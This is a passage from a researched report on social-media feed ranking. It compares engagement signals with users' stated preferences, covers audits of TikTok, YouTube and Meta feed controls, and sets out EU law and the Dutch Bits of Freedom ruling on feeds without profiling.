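| Measure | Engagement ranking | Ranking by stated preference |
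|---|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Anger readers felt | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| Happiness readers felt | +0.12 | +0.44 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| How much readers wanted the tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 |
| How much they wanted the political tweets | −0.18 | +0.79 |

Engagement was a weak guide to what Twitter users wanted overall and a misleading one for political tweets. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that users wanted 64.8% of the tweets in Twitter's engagement-based feed and 62.6% of those in the chronological feed, and rejected about 13% of each. But they rejected 22% of the political tweets in the engagement-based feed, compared with 16% in the chronological feed.

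The much higher score for the stated-preference feed is an upper limit, because the researchers ranked the tweets by the same answers they then used to judge the ranking. A real platform would have to predict most of those answers.

Ranking by stated preference also had a drawback, because it reduced hostility mainly by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents still appeared in 33% of the political tweets, almost the same as the 34% under engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues tried subtracting half a point from the score of every tweet that was hostile to a political group. A hostile tweet that someone wanted then scored 0.5, which still put it above a tweet they were indifferent to. The penalty cut the share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents to 17%, and readers wanted the resulting tweets just as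 much.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study covered only the top of each feed at one moment. The question was also framed for someone already using Twitter, so the answers can show which tweets Ana would rather see, but not whether she would rather not be using Twitter at all.

### Likes, replies and saved posts

Some kinds of engagement are better evidence of what people want than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users said they held, such as tradition, caring for others and preserving nature. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated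 and −1 when one reverses the other.

Posts from the accounts users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, X's ranking tended to favour the ones expressing values the users cared about less. The correlation between the ranking and users' values was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A second study also found a mismatch for Democrats, but a very slight match for Republicans.

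People's actions may explain this. Reposts matched users' values quite well (0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans), and so did likes (0.25 and 0.22). Replies hardly matched them (−0.07 and 0.06), probably because people often reply to posts they disagree with. In X's August code, a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like. If Ana tends to argue with posts that offend her, a system that predicts her replies well will show her more of those posts.

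The evidence about replies is thin. Epstein and colleagues had 961 actions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagements were replies, which would be about 65. They say researchers still need to test the explanation with an experiment. People's values are also a less direct guide to what they want than their answers about particular posts, since someone who cares about nature may still want football news.

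*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop where 18 participants, including representatives of seven large platforms, reported similar differences. They said that deliberate actions, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, tend to be more valuable than quick ones for keeping users in the long run. In 2012, YouTube began to optimise for watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the service in the long run.

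Pinterest has tested an even more deliberate signal, whether people go back to something they saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month live test with about 12 million users in each group. Ranking items partly by how likely people were predicted to return to them raised clicks on saved items by 0.95% to 1.42%. This signal could distinguish a recipe that Ana cooks from a clip she forgets. It would be less useful for a news story, which she may value highly but read only once.

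### Short tests and long tests

Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which the result reversed when the test ran longer.

Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking score for a random group of users. This mainly stopped the ranking from holding back clickbait and pages built mostly to show ads. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more views of posts. After two years they were less active than other users. YouTube did the opposite and lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

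A company that stopped either test early would have drawn the wrong conclusion even about its own interests, perhaps because people need time to learn that a feed is wasting their time. But companies can't easily run every test for years. A ranking formula may have hundreds of terms, and finding the weights that keep the most users would take many large, long experiments.

### Ranking by survey answers

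Asking people whether they want a post is a quicker way to find out. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts in some way. A platform can ask about only a tiny share of what people see, so engineers train a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would respond. The prediction can be another term in the ranking score.

In the earlier example, post A scored 0.70 for Ana and post B scored 0.90, because the company gave so much weight to comments. Suppose a model predicts that she has a 0.8 chance of saying that A was worth her time and a 0.3 chance of saying the same about B. If the company gives this prediction a weight of 1, A rises to 1.50 and B to 1.20, so A ranks first. Any weight above 0.4 would put A ahead. The survey gives Ana's opinion some influence, but the company decides how much by choosing the weight.

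Meta now does this for Reels, Facebook's short videos. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that randomly chosen users are asked to rate from one to five how well a video fits their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the model trained on these ratings increased engagement, retention and satisfaction, and helped more niche videos reach viewers. Lakhani's *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement* (2026) gives Meta's figures for precision, the share of videos identified as true interests that really were. Precision was 48.3% with the usual signals and 63.2% with the survey model. Survey answers probably also decided what counted as a true interest, which would have favoured the model trained on them.

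Meta's question also measures only how well a video matches a person's interests. At half past midnight, Ana might truthfully give a comedy clip five out of five even though she wishes she were asleep. Asking her the next morning, "Are you glad you spent time on this?" would come closer to showing what she wants.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a similar system on another short-video platform. In a seven-day live test on 5.1% of the traffic, satisfaction in surveys, watch time and a measure of retention all rose. The paper presents this as sustained value for users, but Facebook's and YouTube's experience suggests that seven days is too short to tell.

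These results show that a company can listen to its users more and increase engagement too by adding survey answers to its ranking, at least when that ranking was based mostly on behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues found in 2024 that several platforms had private evidence that at least one of their survey models correlated with higher long-term retention, though others didn't.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

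Researchers have also changed the ranking on large platforms without the companies' involvement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. A browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 posts in each feed and could reorder, remove or add to them before the person saw them. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election.

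The researchers randomly assigned people to keep the platforms' own rankings or to get one of five alternatives:

- raising constructive posts, such as those showing curiosity or compassion
- raising constructive posts and lowering toxic ones
- replacing some political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans
- replacing some political posts with ones that people in both parties would probably value
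- adding news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views

The table shows the average effect of the five alternatives.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Gap between feelings about one's own party and the other party, out of 100 | −1.5 points |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Quality of people's experiences on social media, by their own account | −0.04 standard deviations |

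Four of the five rankings were meant to reduce political hostility, and the fifth, which added news, was meant to increase people's knowledge of the news, so the experiment doesn't directly test what users wanted. It does provide evidence on whether time spent rises and falls with the quality of the experience people report. On Facebook and Reddit, both went down. On X, time spent went up, although participants across the whole study reported slightly worse experiences on average. Because that average isn't specific to X, it doesn't establish that X users spent more time and enjoyed it less.

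The added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes accounted for most of the decline in people's experiences. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and unwelcome ideas can be unpleasant, and that these rankings may also have removed posts that people valued. Ranking constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower reduced hostility without a statistically significant decline in experience. All of these effects were small, and the study found no effect on well-being. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

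Outsiders increased the time these users spent on X while aiming at something else, which also means that X's own ranking wasn't getting as much time from them as it could. A defender of X therefore can't assume that its feed interprets even people's behaviour as well as possible.

### Whether better prediction would help

Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that the aim of predicting behaviour is itself the problem, however well a system does it. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system trained on behaviour mostly learns to provoke such reactions. The posts it shows shape what people do next, which becomes new training data. Lerman argues that, across millions of users, this encourages outrage, envy and hostility between groups.

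On this account, more data of the same kind won't help, and better predictions may make recommendations worse. Suppose a system estimates a 70% chance that Ana will finish a clip at midnight, when the true figure is 90%. Correcting the error makes the prediction more accurate, but it also moves the clip up her feed when she would rather be asleep.

Lerman also discusses MusicLab, a 2006 experiment in which people could listen to unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that got an early lead moved up the list and attracted more downloads. The winners varied widely between groups that started out the same, and a song's quality was a poor predictor of its popularity. A download partly reflected the song's position in the list, as well as how much the listener liked it.

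Lerman's argument, like Brown's about second-order desires, is more convincing for watch time than for deliberate behaviour, such as reposting something or returning to a saved recipe. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise think that even a small amount of extra data could help a platform work out whether its content is valuable or merely hard to stop consuming. The claim that systems mostly learn to provoke reactions fits Milli and colleagues' results on political tweets better than their other results, since users slightly preferred Twitter's choices overall.

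### The defence of engagement

One practical argument for using engagement is that a platform has to pick the next post immediately, so it needs something it can measure. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a goal as broad as keeping users entertained is no help in choosing between particular posts. Platforms also have far more behaviour to measure than opinions. In one study of donated records, TikTok users saw an average of 332 videos a day. If TikTok asked one of these users about a single video each month, it would have about 10,000 watch times for every answer.

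The answers also have errors. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Most people choose 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube once tried to spread the answers out by offering options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". People also respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. A company can try out questions until it finds a harmless-sounding one it can use to justify a change it already wanted to make.

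Many people don't answer surveys. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender built for research. Its developers needed surveys to learn what passive readers thought of the recommendations, but very few people completed the weekly ones, even though the developers kept them short.

These are strong reasons not to replace engagement with surveys, but few critics propose that. Milli and colleagues, for example, want platforms to give stated preferences more weight alongside behaviour. An imperfect survey can still be informative if it corrects a mistake that all the behavioural signals share.

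Retention is a better argument that engagement shows what people want. People decide whether to come back to an app when they aren't in the middle of a feed, so the decision is usually more deliberate than watching one more clip. In the two-selves model, the reflective self makes this decision. Platforms have found in long-running experiments that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back more often than a chronological feed does. Defenders can argue that more people would leave if these feeds made them worse off.

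In the model, Ana comes back whether her visits are worth 20 or 1, as long as they are worth more than nothing. Retention can therefore show that a feed is better than no feed, but not that it is nearly as good as it could be. Even that conclusion depends on the assumption that people open apps deliberately, and many open them out of habit or because their friends are there. Retention is still better evidence than watch time, because over months or years it can expose clickbait that looks successful in the first few weeks.

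Defenders can also point out that changes to ranking rarely have much effect on how people say they feel. In 2018 Facebook began to favour what it called meaningful social interaction, and compared the results with those of users who kept the old ranking. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Ranking may therefore matter less than critics think, although an average can hide large effects on a few people, and these experiments can't show what would happen if a new ranking changed what everyone else posted.

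### Findings that would separate the two sides

The two sides should expect different results from a feed with pauses. In the model, a pause after each item would give the reflective self a chance to leave. Ana's visits would stay at 20 items with content that holds her interest but fall from 19 to 10 with moreish content. Researchers could add such pauses to real feeds for a random group of users. If people carried on as before, their long visits would be good evidence that they wanted to stay. If visits became much shorter and people chose to keep the pauses afterwards, they probably hadn't wanted to spend the extra time. Shorter visits alone wouldn't show this, because an annoying interruption could shorten any visit.

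A second experiment would compare rankings directly by giving each participant several months with a feed ranked by predicted engagement and several months with one ranked mainly by predicted survey answers, in random order and without saying which was which. The researchers would then ask each person, when they weren't scrolling, which feed they wanted to keep. Defenders of engagement would have a strong case if most people chose the engagement feed. If most people chose the other feed despite spending less time on it, time spent would be a poor guide to what they wanted.

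Platforms could also learn more from tests they already run. Averages such as Meta's combine posts that people watch and approve of with posts that they watch but say they don't want, and the dispute is about the second kind. A company could remove some of those posts at random for six months, then publish how many users came back and whether they were happier with their feeds.

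## Whether platform controls change what people see

If behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people want, one remedy is to let them correct their feeds. Large platforms have long offered buttons such as "Not Interested", and in 2026 Meta added ways for people to describe their preferences in words. These controls give Ana power over her feed only if it changes when she uses them and doesn't soon change back.

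### What people can now ask for

On 13 October 2026 Facebook launched a version of its Your Algorithm control that accepts requests in ordinary language. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that users can add or remove the interests Facebook has inferred, or type what they want into a chatbot prompt. The control covers the main feed and Reels, and Facebook says its system responds immediately. When someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked. If Ana rejects a video of a fight at a football match, she can explain that she objects to the fighting, not the football.

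Meta uses language models to interpret these requests and combines them with its existing signals, as Trattner (2026) notes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* If Ana asks for less football, Meta therefore weighs her request against the evidence that she watches it.

Instagram first tested its editable list of interests, which Guo and colleagues describe, on Reels in October 2025, and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. But users can't ask it for more posts from the accounts they follow, according to the full headline of Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026). Social Media Today quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, as saying that choosing whom to follow used to be a meaningful way for people to shape their experience, but "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. Later in June, Instagram was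 testing easier ways to reach the list, such as dragging the home screen down. Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that these experiments still didn't address some of users' biggest requests.

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users could at first request changes to their feed only in public, by publishing a post that began "Dear Algo". Threads rejects requests for content it doesn't allow or recommend, and for topics on which it has too few posts. It labels the posts it shows in response to accepted requests, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. Users can view their active requests, and Social Media Today reports that they can also apply someone else's request to their own feed by reposting it. In June 2026 Threads added a private version, Your Algo, in which users choose whether a request lasts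 one, three or seven days.

TikTok's Manage Topics tool has sliders for broad topics such as sport, travel and food, but moving a slider all the way down doesn't remove a topic entirely. TikTok has also added keyword filters that catch related words, so someone who filters out "remodeling" will also see less about "renovation" (*Social media's next evolution*, Ammon News, 2026, reprinted from TechCrunch).

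### Topics and objectives

These controls mainly change the subject matter of a feed, whereas MySky's sliders also change the objective weights.

Meta's *User Control* (2026) lists about twenty controls across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. People can hide posts containing certain words, turn off recommendations of political content, or "snooze" all suggested posts for 30 days. None of the controls on the list adjusts the objective weights. The closest is the option to see posts from followed accounts in chronological order, which replaces the ranking score entirely. If Ana only wants comments to count for less, switching to this feed also removes the new jazz musicians she likes being shown.

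Two other controls on the list relate to Ana's late nights. A daily time limit sends her a reminder, and a sleep mode stops notifications during the hours she chooses. Meta doesn't say that either one affects the ranking. If Ana dismisses the reminder at midnight, she returns to a feed that still favours whatever she is most likely to watch.

Requests in plain words could make it harder to tell whether a control changes the topics people see or the objective the ranking optimises. Suppose Ana types "fewer posts that just want me to argue". She is complaining about what the ranking rewards, and a language model could probably understand that. But Facebook offers to show people more or less of something, not to score posts differently. It might demote a few angry posts but still give predicted comments the same weight in the ranking. Researchers could check by making the same request from test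 accounts and seeing whether heavily commented posts became less common across all topics.

### Testing TikTok with copied accounts

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether people can get rid of a topic on TikTok once the system has learned that they like it. They ran the mobile app on simulated Android phones, because earlier audits had mostly used the website and about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices. Their automated accounts covered cooking, fitness and sports betting.

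A language model classified each video as on or off topic from its description, hashtags and other text. It agreed with the majority of four human raters about 94% to 96% of the time. It missed about a fifth of cooking videos, so the real figures for cooking are probably somewhat higher than reported.

The researchers first signalled an interest in a topic to TikTok. An account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in its For You feed. It watched every video on the topic in full and skipped the others within two seconds. A baseline account skipped everything. The table shows how many of the 200 videos were on the topic.

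| Topic | Account that showed an interest | Baseline account |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 89 | 17 |
| Fitness | 76 | 3 |
| Sports betting | 89 | 3 |

To compare different ways of rejecting a topic, the researchers cloned the accounts. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok about what each account watched, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it again. The new account then had the same viewing history without having played any videos.

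The researchers checked this method by copying a cooking account four times. They then requested the next 200 videos for the original, the four copies and three fresh accounts, without telling TikTok that anyone had watched or skipped them. The copies received many more cooking videos than the fresh accounts, and their results didn't differ significantly from the original's.

In the next test, the researchers made six copies of a cooking account. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not Interested". Each account scrolled through 200 videos, so each pair saw 400.

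| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

Skipping cut the share of cooking videos by almost half, while pressing "Not Interested" cut it by 84%, to a level not significantly different from the baseline. The button had this effect even though the accounts using it watched each cooking video first, which normally leads to more videos like it. This is encouraging for Ana, who watches clips she would rather not see.

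The researchers compared skipping with the button five times for each topic. Unwanted content decreased over time with both methods. The button worked significantly better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs: three for cooking, three for fitness and four for betting. There was no clear difference in the other five.

The most effective control, "Not Interested", was also hard to find. Users had to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video to reach it.

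### When the accounts began watching again

The last stage tested what happens when someone goes back to a topic. In each run, two accounts had been skipping the topic and two had been marking it "Not Interested". One account from each pair then began watching the topic again while its partner carried on as before. The researchers counted a relapse if, over the next 200 videos, the account that had resumed watching received significantly more on the topic than its partner.

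| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The accounts that relapsed had started watching every video on the topic that appeared. Kaplan and colleagues leave this out of their abstract, where they write that the topic dominates many accounts' feeds again once the accounts "cease to indicate disinterest". This could suggest that unwanted videos come back by themselves. The experiment can't show whether they do, because no account stopped pressing the button and then skipped videos on the topic.

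Pressing "Not Interested" seems to have had some lasting effect, even on accounts that later watched videos on the topic they had rejected. In each "Not Interested" pair, both accounts watched these videos, but only one still pressed the button afterwards. In ten of fifteen runs, the account that had stopped pressing it didn't receive significantly more videos on the topic than the one that continued.

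A relapse by this definition can also be smaller than the abstract's word "dominated" suggests. Suppose the account that keeps rejecting cooking receives 10 cooking videos out of 200. On a standard two-sided test at the researchers' 99% level, the other account counts as relapsing if it receives at least 25, far fewer than the 89 in the first stage. Receiving 24 would not count as a relapse, although that is more than twice as many as the rejecting account received.

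Betting may have produced fewer relapses because TikTok shows so little of it, and an account can only start watching a topic again if videos on it appear. TikTok also restricts gambling content, which may have reduced the number of relapses.

Kaplan and colleagues caution that their results may not fully apply to real users. Their accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything, and had no other interests. A real person who rejected fitness videos might start watching gardening videos instead, which would help push fitness out. But few people would reject a topic as persistently as these accounts did. The study also observed TikTok at only one point in time, and the company may since have changed how the button works.

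The researchers also say that their findings don't contradict users who say the button does nothing, because a reduction can be statistically significant and still be smaller than a person expected. Betting made up 1.5% of the baseline feed. The TikTok users who donated their records averaged 332 videos a day, and at that rate the baseline feed would include about five betting videos daily. That would probably satisfy someone who had grown bored with betting, but someone trying to stop gambling might want none at all, and a control that only returns the feed to the baseline would not be enough for them.

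### Mozilla's study of YouTube

An older and larger study by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about YouTube. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covered 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022. They installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. Five groups had a "Stop Recommending" button added to YouTube. In four of these, pressing the button sent YouTube feedback, and the kind of feedback differed between groups. In the fifth, the button did nothing. The sixth group had no button.

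Mozilla's *Does this button work?* counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had already rejected. Research assistants compared 44,434 pairs of videos for similarity, and a machine-learning model assessed the rest. The table shows the results for the pairs that the assistants judged. The last column shows how many bad recommendations would remain for every 100 that people saw when the button did nothing.

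| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented | Remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

Mozilla concluded that people are right to feel that the controls don't change their recommendations. Its own figures don't fully support this, since removing 43% of unwanted recommendations is a noticeable change. Its survey responses also varied more than the conclusion suggests. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports that 39.3% of respondents saw no change after using the controls and 23% had mixed results, but 27.6% said the unwanted videos stopped.

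Some people found that the effect wore off. One volunteer removed a video about a grandmother's bones from their watch history, but similar medical stories kept appearing for at least three months. Another said the algorithm seemed "incapable of remembering a lesson for very long". These cases don't show how common the problem is.

YouTube told Gizmodo that its controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. If so, Mozilla was partly testing the buttons for something YouTube hadn't promised. Someone who presses "Not interested" on a video about miracle cures could still reasonably expect to see fewer such videos. Mozilla recommended labels that state a control's effect, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic".

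YouTube's "Not interested" button prevented 11% of bad recommendations, while TikTok's button cut cooking videos by 84%. The studies differed in platform and year, but also in how much feedback users gave. The 6,147 Mozilla volunteers who rejected anything rejected about five videos each, on any subject, over nearly seven months. The two TikTok accounts rejected nine or ten cooking videos each within 200 videos, which gave TikTok's system a much clearer signal. Mozilla's result may be closer to what an ordinary person gets from an occasional click, and Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok result closer to what a very determined person can achieve.

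Neither study tested the newer topic lists or requests written in plain language. Guo and colleagues' experiment on Instagram is good evidence that adding an interest changes the feed, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing one. Removing an interest is harder if the person still watches videos about it.

### Use of the controls, especially by teenagers

Even an effective control changes little if hardly anyone uses it. Only about 27% of Mozilla's volunteers rejected even one video, although they had installed an extension for a study of recommendations and most had an extra button for rejecting videos. Social Media Today predicts of Instagram's topic list that "People won't use it", and argues that Meta is counting on this because automated recommendations drive the time people spend in its apps. The article gives no usage figures, so this is a guess about both users and Meta, though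 a plausible one given how little most people change their settings elsewhere.

Teenagers have particular reasons to need controls that work. The Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about one in five American teenagers say they use some platforms "almost constantly". The article describes how Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, examined the five platforms most popular with teenagers (YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook) and identified nine common types of control. Most of the platforms offer some way to intervene directly in personalisation, but the options vary widely and are quite limited.

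Moy also points out that outsiders know little about how platforms label content or how the controls alter feeds. A topic control can only act on videos the platform has labelled with that topic. If Ana's teenage cousin asks for less dieting content, a video called "What I eat in a day" may still get through because the platform has labelled it as cooking. She couldn't tell whether the control had failed or the label was wrong.

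Moy's inventory covers what teenagers can do, not how many of them do it. A control that appears in a menu also may not work. Priyadarshini (2026), in *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features*, reports on a study that tested 86 child safety features and found more than half broken, buried or missing. Safety features include much more than feed controls, so this isn't a failure rate for topic settings, but it is a good reason for researchers to test each control on a working account instead of relying on a platform's list.

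### How long a correction should last

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the friend moves on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. Trattner asks why what people did last month should count for more than what they deliberately ask for today.

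He proposes three requirements. If someone explicitly pauses or removes a topic, it should not reappear during the stated period unless they deliberately change the setting. People should be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the preferences they find useful. Platforms should also explain how they will choose recommendations afterwards.

An example shows why the first requirement rules out treating a request as just another signal. Suppose a system gives each topic an interest score and recommends it whenever the score is above 0.3. Two weeks of reading have raised Ana's score for the illness to 0.9. She asks not to see it any more, and the system subtracts 0.7, which leaves 0.2. Each related video she watches adds 0.02. If friends send her six such videos and she watches them out of politeness, her score reaches 0.32 and the recommendations start again, although nobody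 has cancelled her request. Under Trattner's rule, the topic would stay out of her recommendations however many of these videos she watched.

Threads comes closer to this by giving every request an end date, although that doesn't guarantee the request will have its full effect for the whole period. Requests last only one to seven days, which suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television series, but someone who wanted to avoid dieting posts for a year would have to renew a seven-day request 51 times.

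The main objection is that people's interests change without their telling the platform. Suppose Ben blocks videos about babies at 25, forgets about it, and becomes a father at 30. A system that obeyed the old instruction would ignore any interest he now showed in them. Mozilla accepted part of this argument, acknowledging that one rejection shouldn't necessarily suppress a topic for ever and that what people do afterwards may justify similar recommendations. On this view, TikTok was right to start recommending cooking videos again to accounts that had begun to watch them again.

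But watching is weak evidence that someone has changed their mind. Participants in Mozilla's research described watching videos they didn't want the system to recommend, including guilty pleasures, clickbait and videos they had opened by accident. Ben might watch a baby video only because it was next in the feed and he was slow to scroll past, whereas searching for advice on getting a baby to sleep is a deliberate choice. A system could reasonably learn from the search and ignore the viewing. Trattner's proposal would allow this, because people could still search for a topic they had paused, and a milder "show less" request could adapt to later behaviour as long as the platform made that clear.

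After Ben's third search, the platform could also remind him that he blocked baby videos five years ago and offer to remove the block. This would be a modest extension of the follow-up questions Facebook already asks about individual posts. It would be a bad idea for someone who had blocked betting content in order to stop gambling, since the offer might tempt them. People would need to be able to tell the platform, when they set a block, not to raise the subject again.

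Trattner wants researchers to test corrections over time, for example by checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date. Kaplan and colleagues' copied accounts would suit this well, but the tests would have to run for longer, because each stage of their experiment covered only 200 videos, fewer than the data donors saw on an average day. Longer tests could also include accounts that reject a topic for a week and then skip it without pressing anything, to see whether the correction fades by itself.

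The requirement to explain what comes next matters because other content will replace whatever a user removes. Suppose Ana removes comedy clips from her feed, and the platform honours her request for a year. The ranking still favours whatever she is most likely to keep watching at midnight, so it might replace the comedy with true-crime clips that keep her up just as late. If she removed those too, the same thing could happen again.

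## Whether the law should guarantee a feed without profiling

Ana could refuse to let a platform infer her interests at all, instead of removing topics one at a time. European Union law already gives users of the largest platforms this option. Australia's parliament passed a law in November 2026, and the government plans to use it to let people choose which feed opens first. How much such laws help Ana depends on what replaces the profiled feed and on whether her choice lasts.

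### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any ways users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users choose one and change their choice at any time, directly from the part of the app where the content appears.

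Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to infer someone's interests or traits.

Article 38 doesn't specify what this option should look like. TikTok said in 2023 that its version would show popular local and global videos, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. TikTok can list popular videos without inferring anything about Ana, but Netflix's researchers used this kind of impersonal ranking as the baseline they tried to improve on. Ana can refuse predictions based on her data, but TikTok still decides how to rank what she sees instead.

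The Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Trattner points to an analysis by Peter Chapman of whether these audits test actual changes. An auditor could confirm that a setting exists without finding out whether it does anything. Kaplan and colleagues' work on TikTok suggests a better test. Their account with an interest in cooking received about five times as many cooking videos as their baseline account. If an auditor switched both accounts to the feed without profiling, they should receive roughly the same number of cooking videos. A large remaining gap would suggest that the cooking account's history was still affecting its feed.

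The European Commission has gone further for children. According to Trattner, its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors advise platforms to let children reset their recommendations completely and permanently, and to make sure that any feedback children give has a quick and lasting effect on the feed. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when judging whether platforms are meeting their duties to minors. Trattner notes that Articles 27 and 38 don't give users a general right to a reset.

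A reset might not help Ana for long. Instagram already offers one, but then personalises the feed again based on what people do next. If Ana reset her feed on Monday and watched comedy clips at midnight for the rest of the week, the clips would probably come back.

The Commission was also still preparing a Digital Fairness Act in November 2026. The act may deal with unfair personalisation, but it gives users no new rights yet.

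### The Dutch case against Meta

A platform can offer a feed without profiling and still make it hard to use. In September 2025 a Dutch digital-rights group, Bits of Freedom, sued Meta over the design of Facebook and Instagram. Both apps had a feed without profiling, but they returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved between sections. In a statement on the ruling, Bits of Freedom (2025) said that Meta had put the feed without profiling behind a logo, where it was hard to find. People who chose that feed also lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages.

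The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. It reasoned that choosing a feed without profiling takes a deliberate act, so someone who then moves to another section hasn't deliberately chosen to be profiled again. The court said that having to repeat the choice leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes people's autonomy (quoted in Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The court also connected the choice to people's freedom to gather information, which was especially important before the Dutch elections that month.

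The court gave Meta two weeks to make people's choices persist and to make the option easy to reach in the sections where it was hard to find. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) records that the appeal court suspended enforcement until 31 December, so Meta didn't have to make the changes before the elections. It also records Meta's statement that it introduced them on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4% of users, who would have to wait until mid-March because of technical problems.

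On 10 March the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty. Meta had faced a fine of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, capped at €5 million, so the fines would have stopped after 50 days. The new cap of €10 million extends this to 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for a cap of €100 million, which would have allowed 1,000 days of fines.

Bits of Freedom didn't win everything. It argued that the small downward arrow beside "For You" on Instagram didn't signal another feed clearly enough, but the court found that people would recognise it as a menu. The court also didn't rule on the loss of features such as Direct Messages, because Bits of Freedom hadn't made a specific claim about it. This leaves a gap in the protection. If Ana has to give up convenient access to her messages to avoid profiling, keeping the profiled feed is weak evidence that she agrees to it.

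The case is not over, because these were preliminary proceedings. Meta stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the law during this appeal, but it plans to contest it in a full case. It has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The changes cover users in the Netherlands, and Fabbri writes that a win for Meta could bring back the design used in the rest of the EU.

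Meta argues that the issue belongs to the Commission and European regulators, not national courts. But by July 2026 the Commission hadn't published an official interpretation of Article 27's requirement for an accessible choice. In August 2025 it was still seeking outside experts to study, among other things, how often people switch to a feed without profiling. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether few people want the option or few find it.

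### What Australia's parliament voted for

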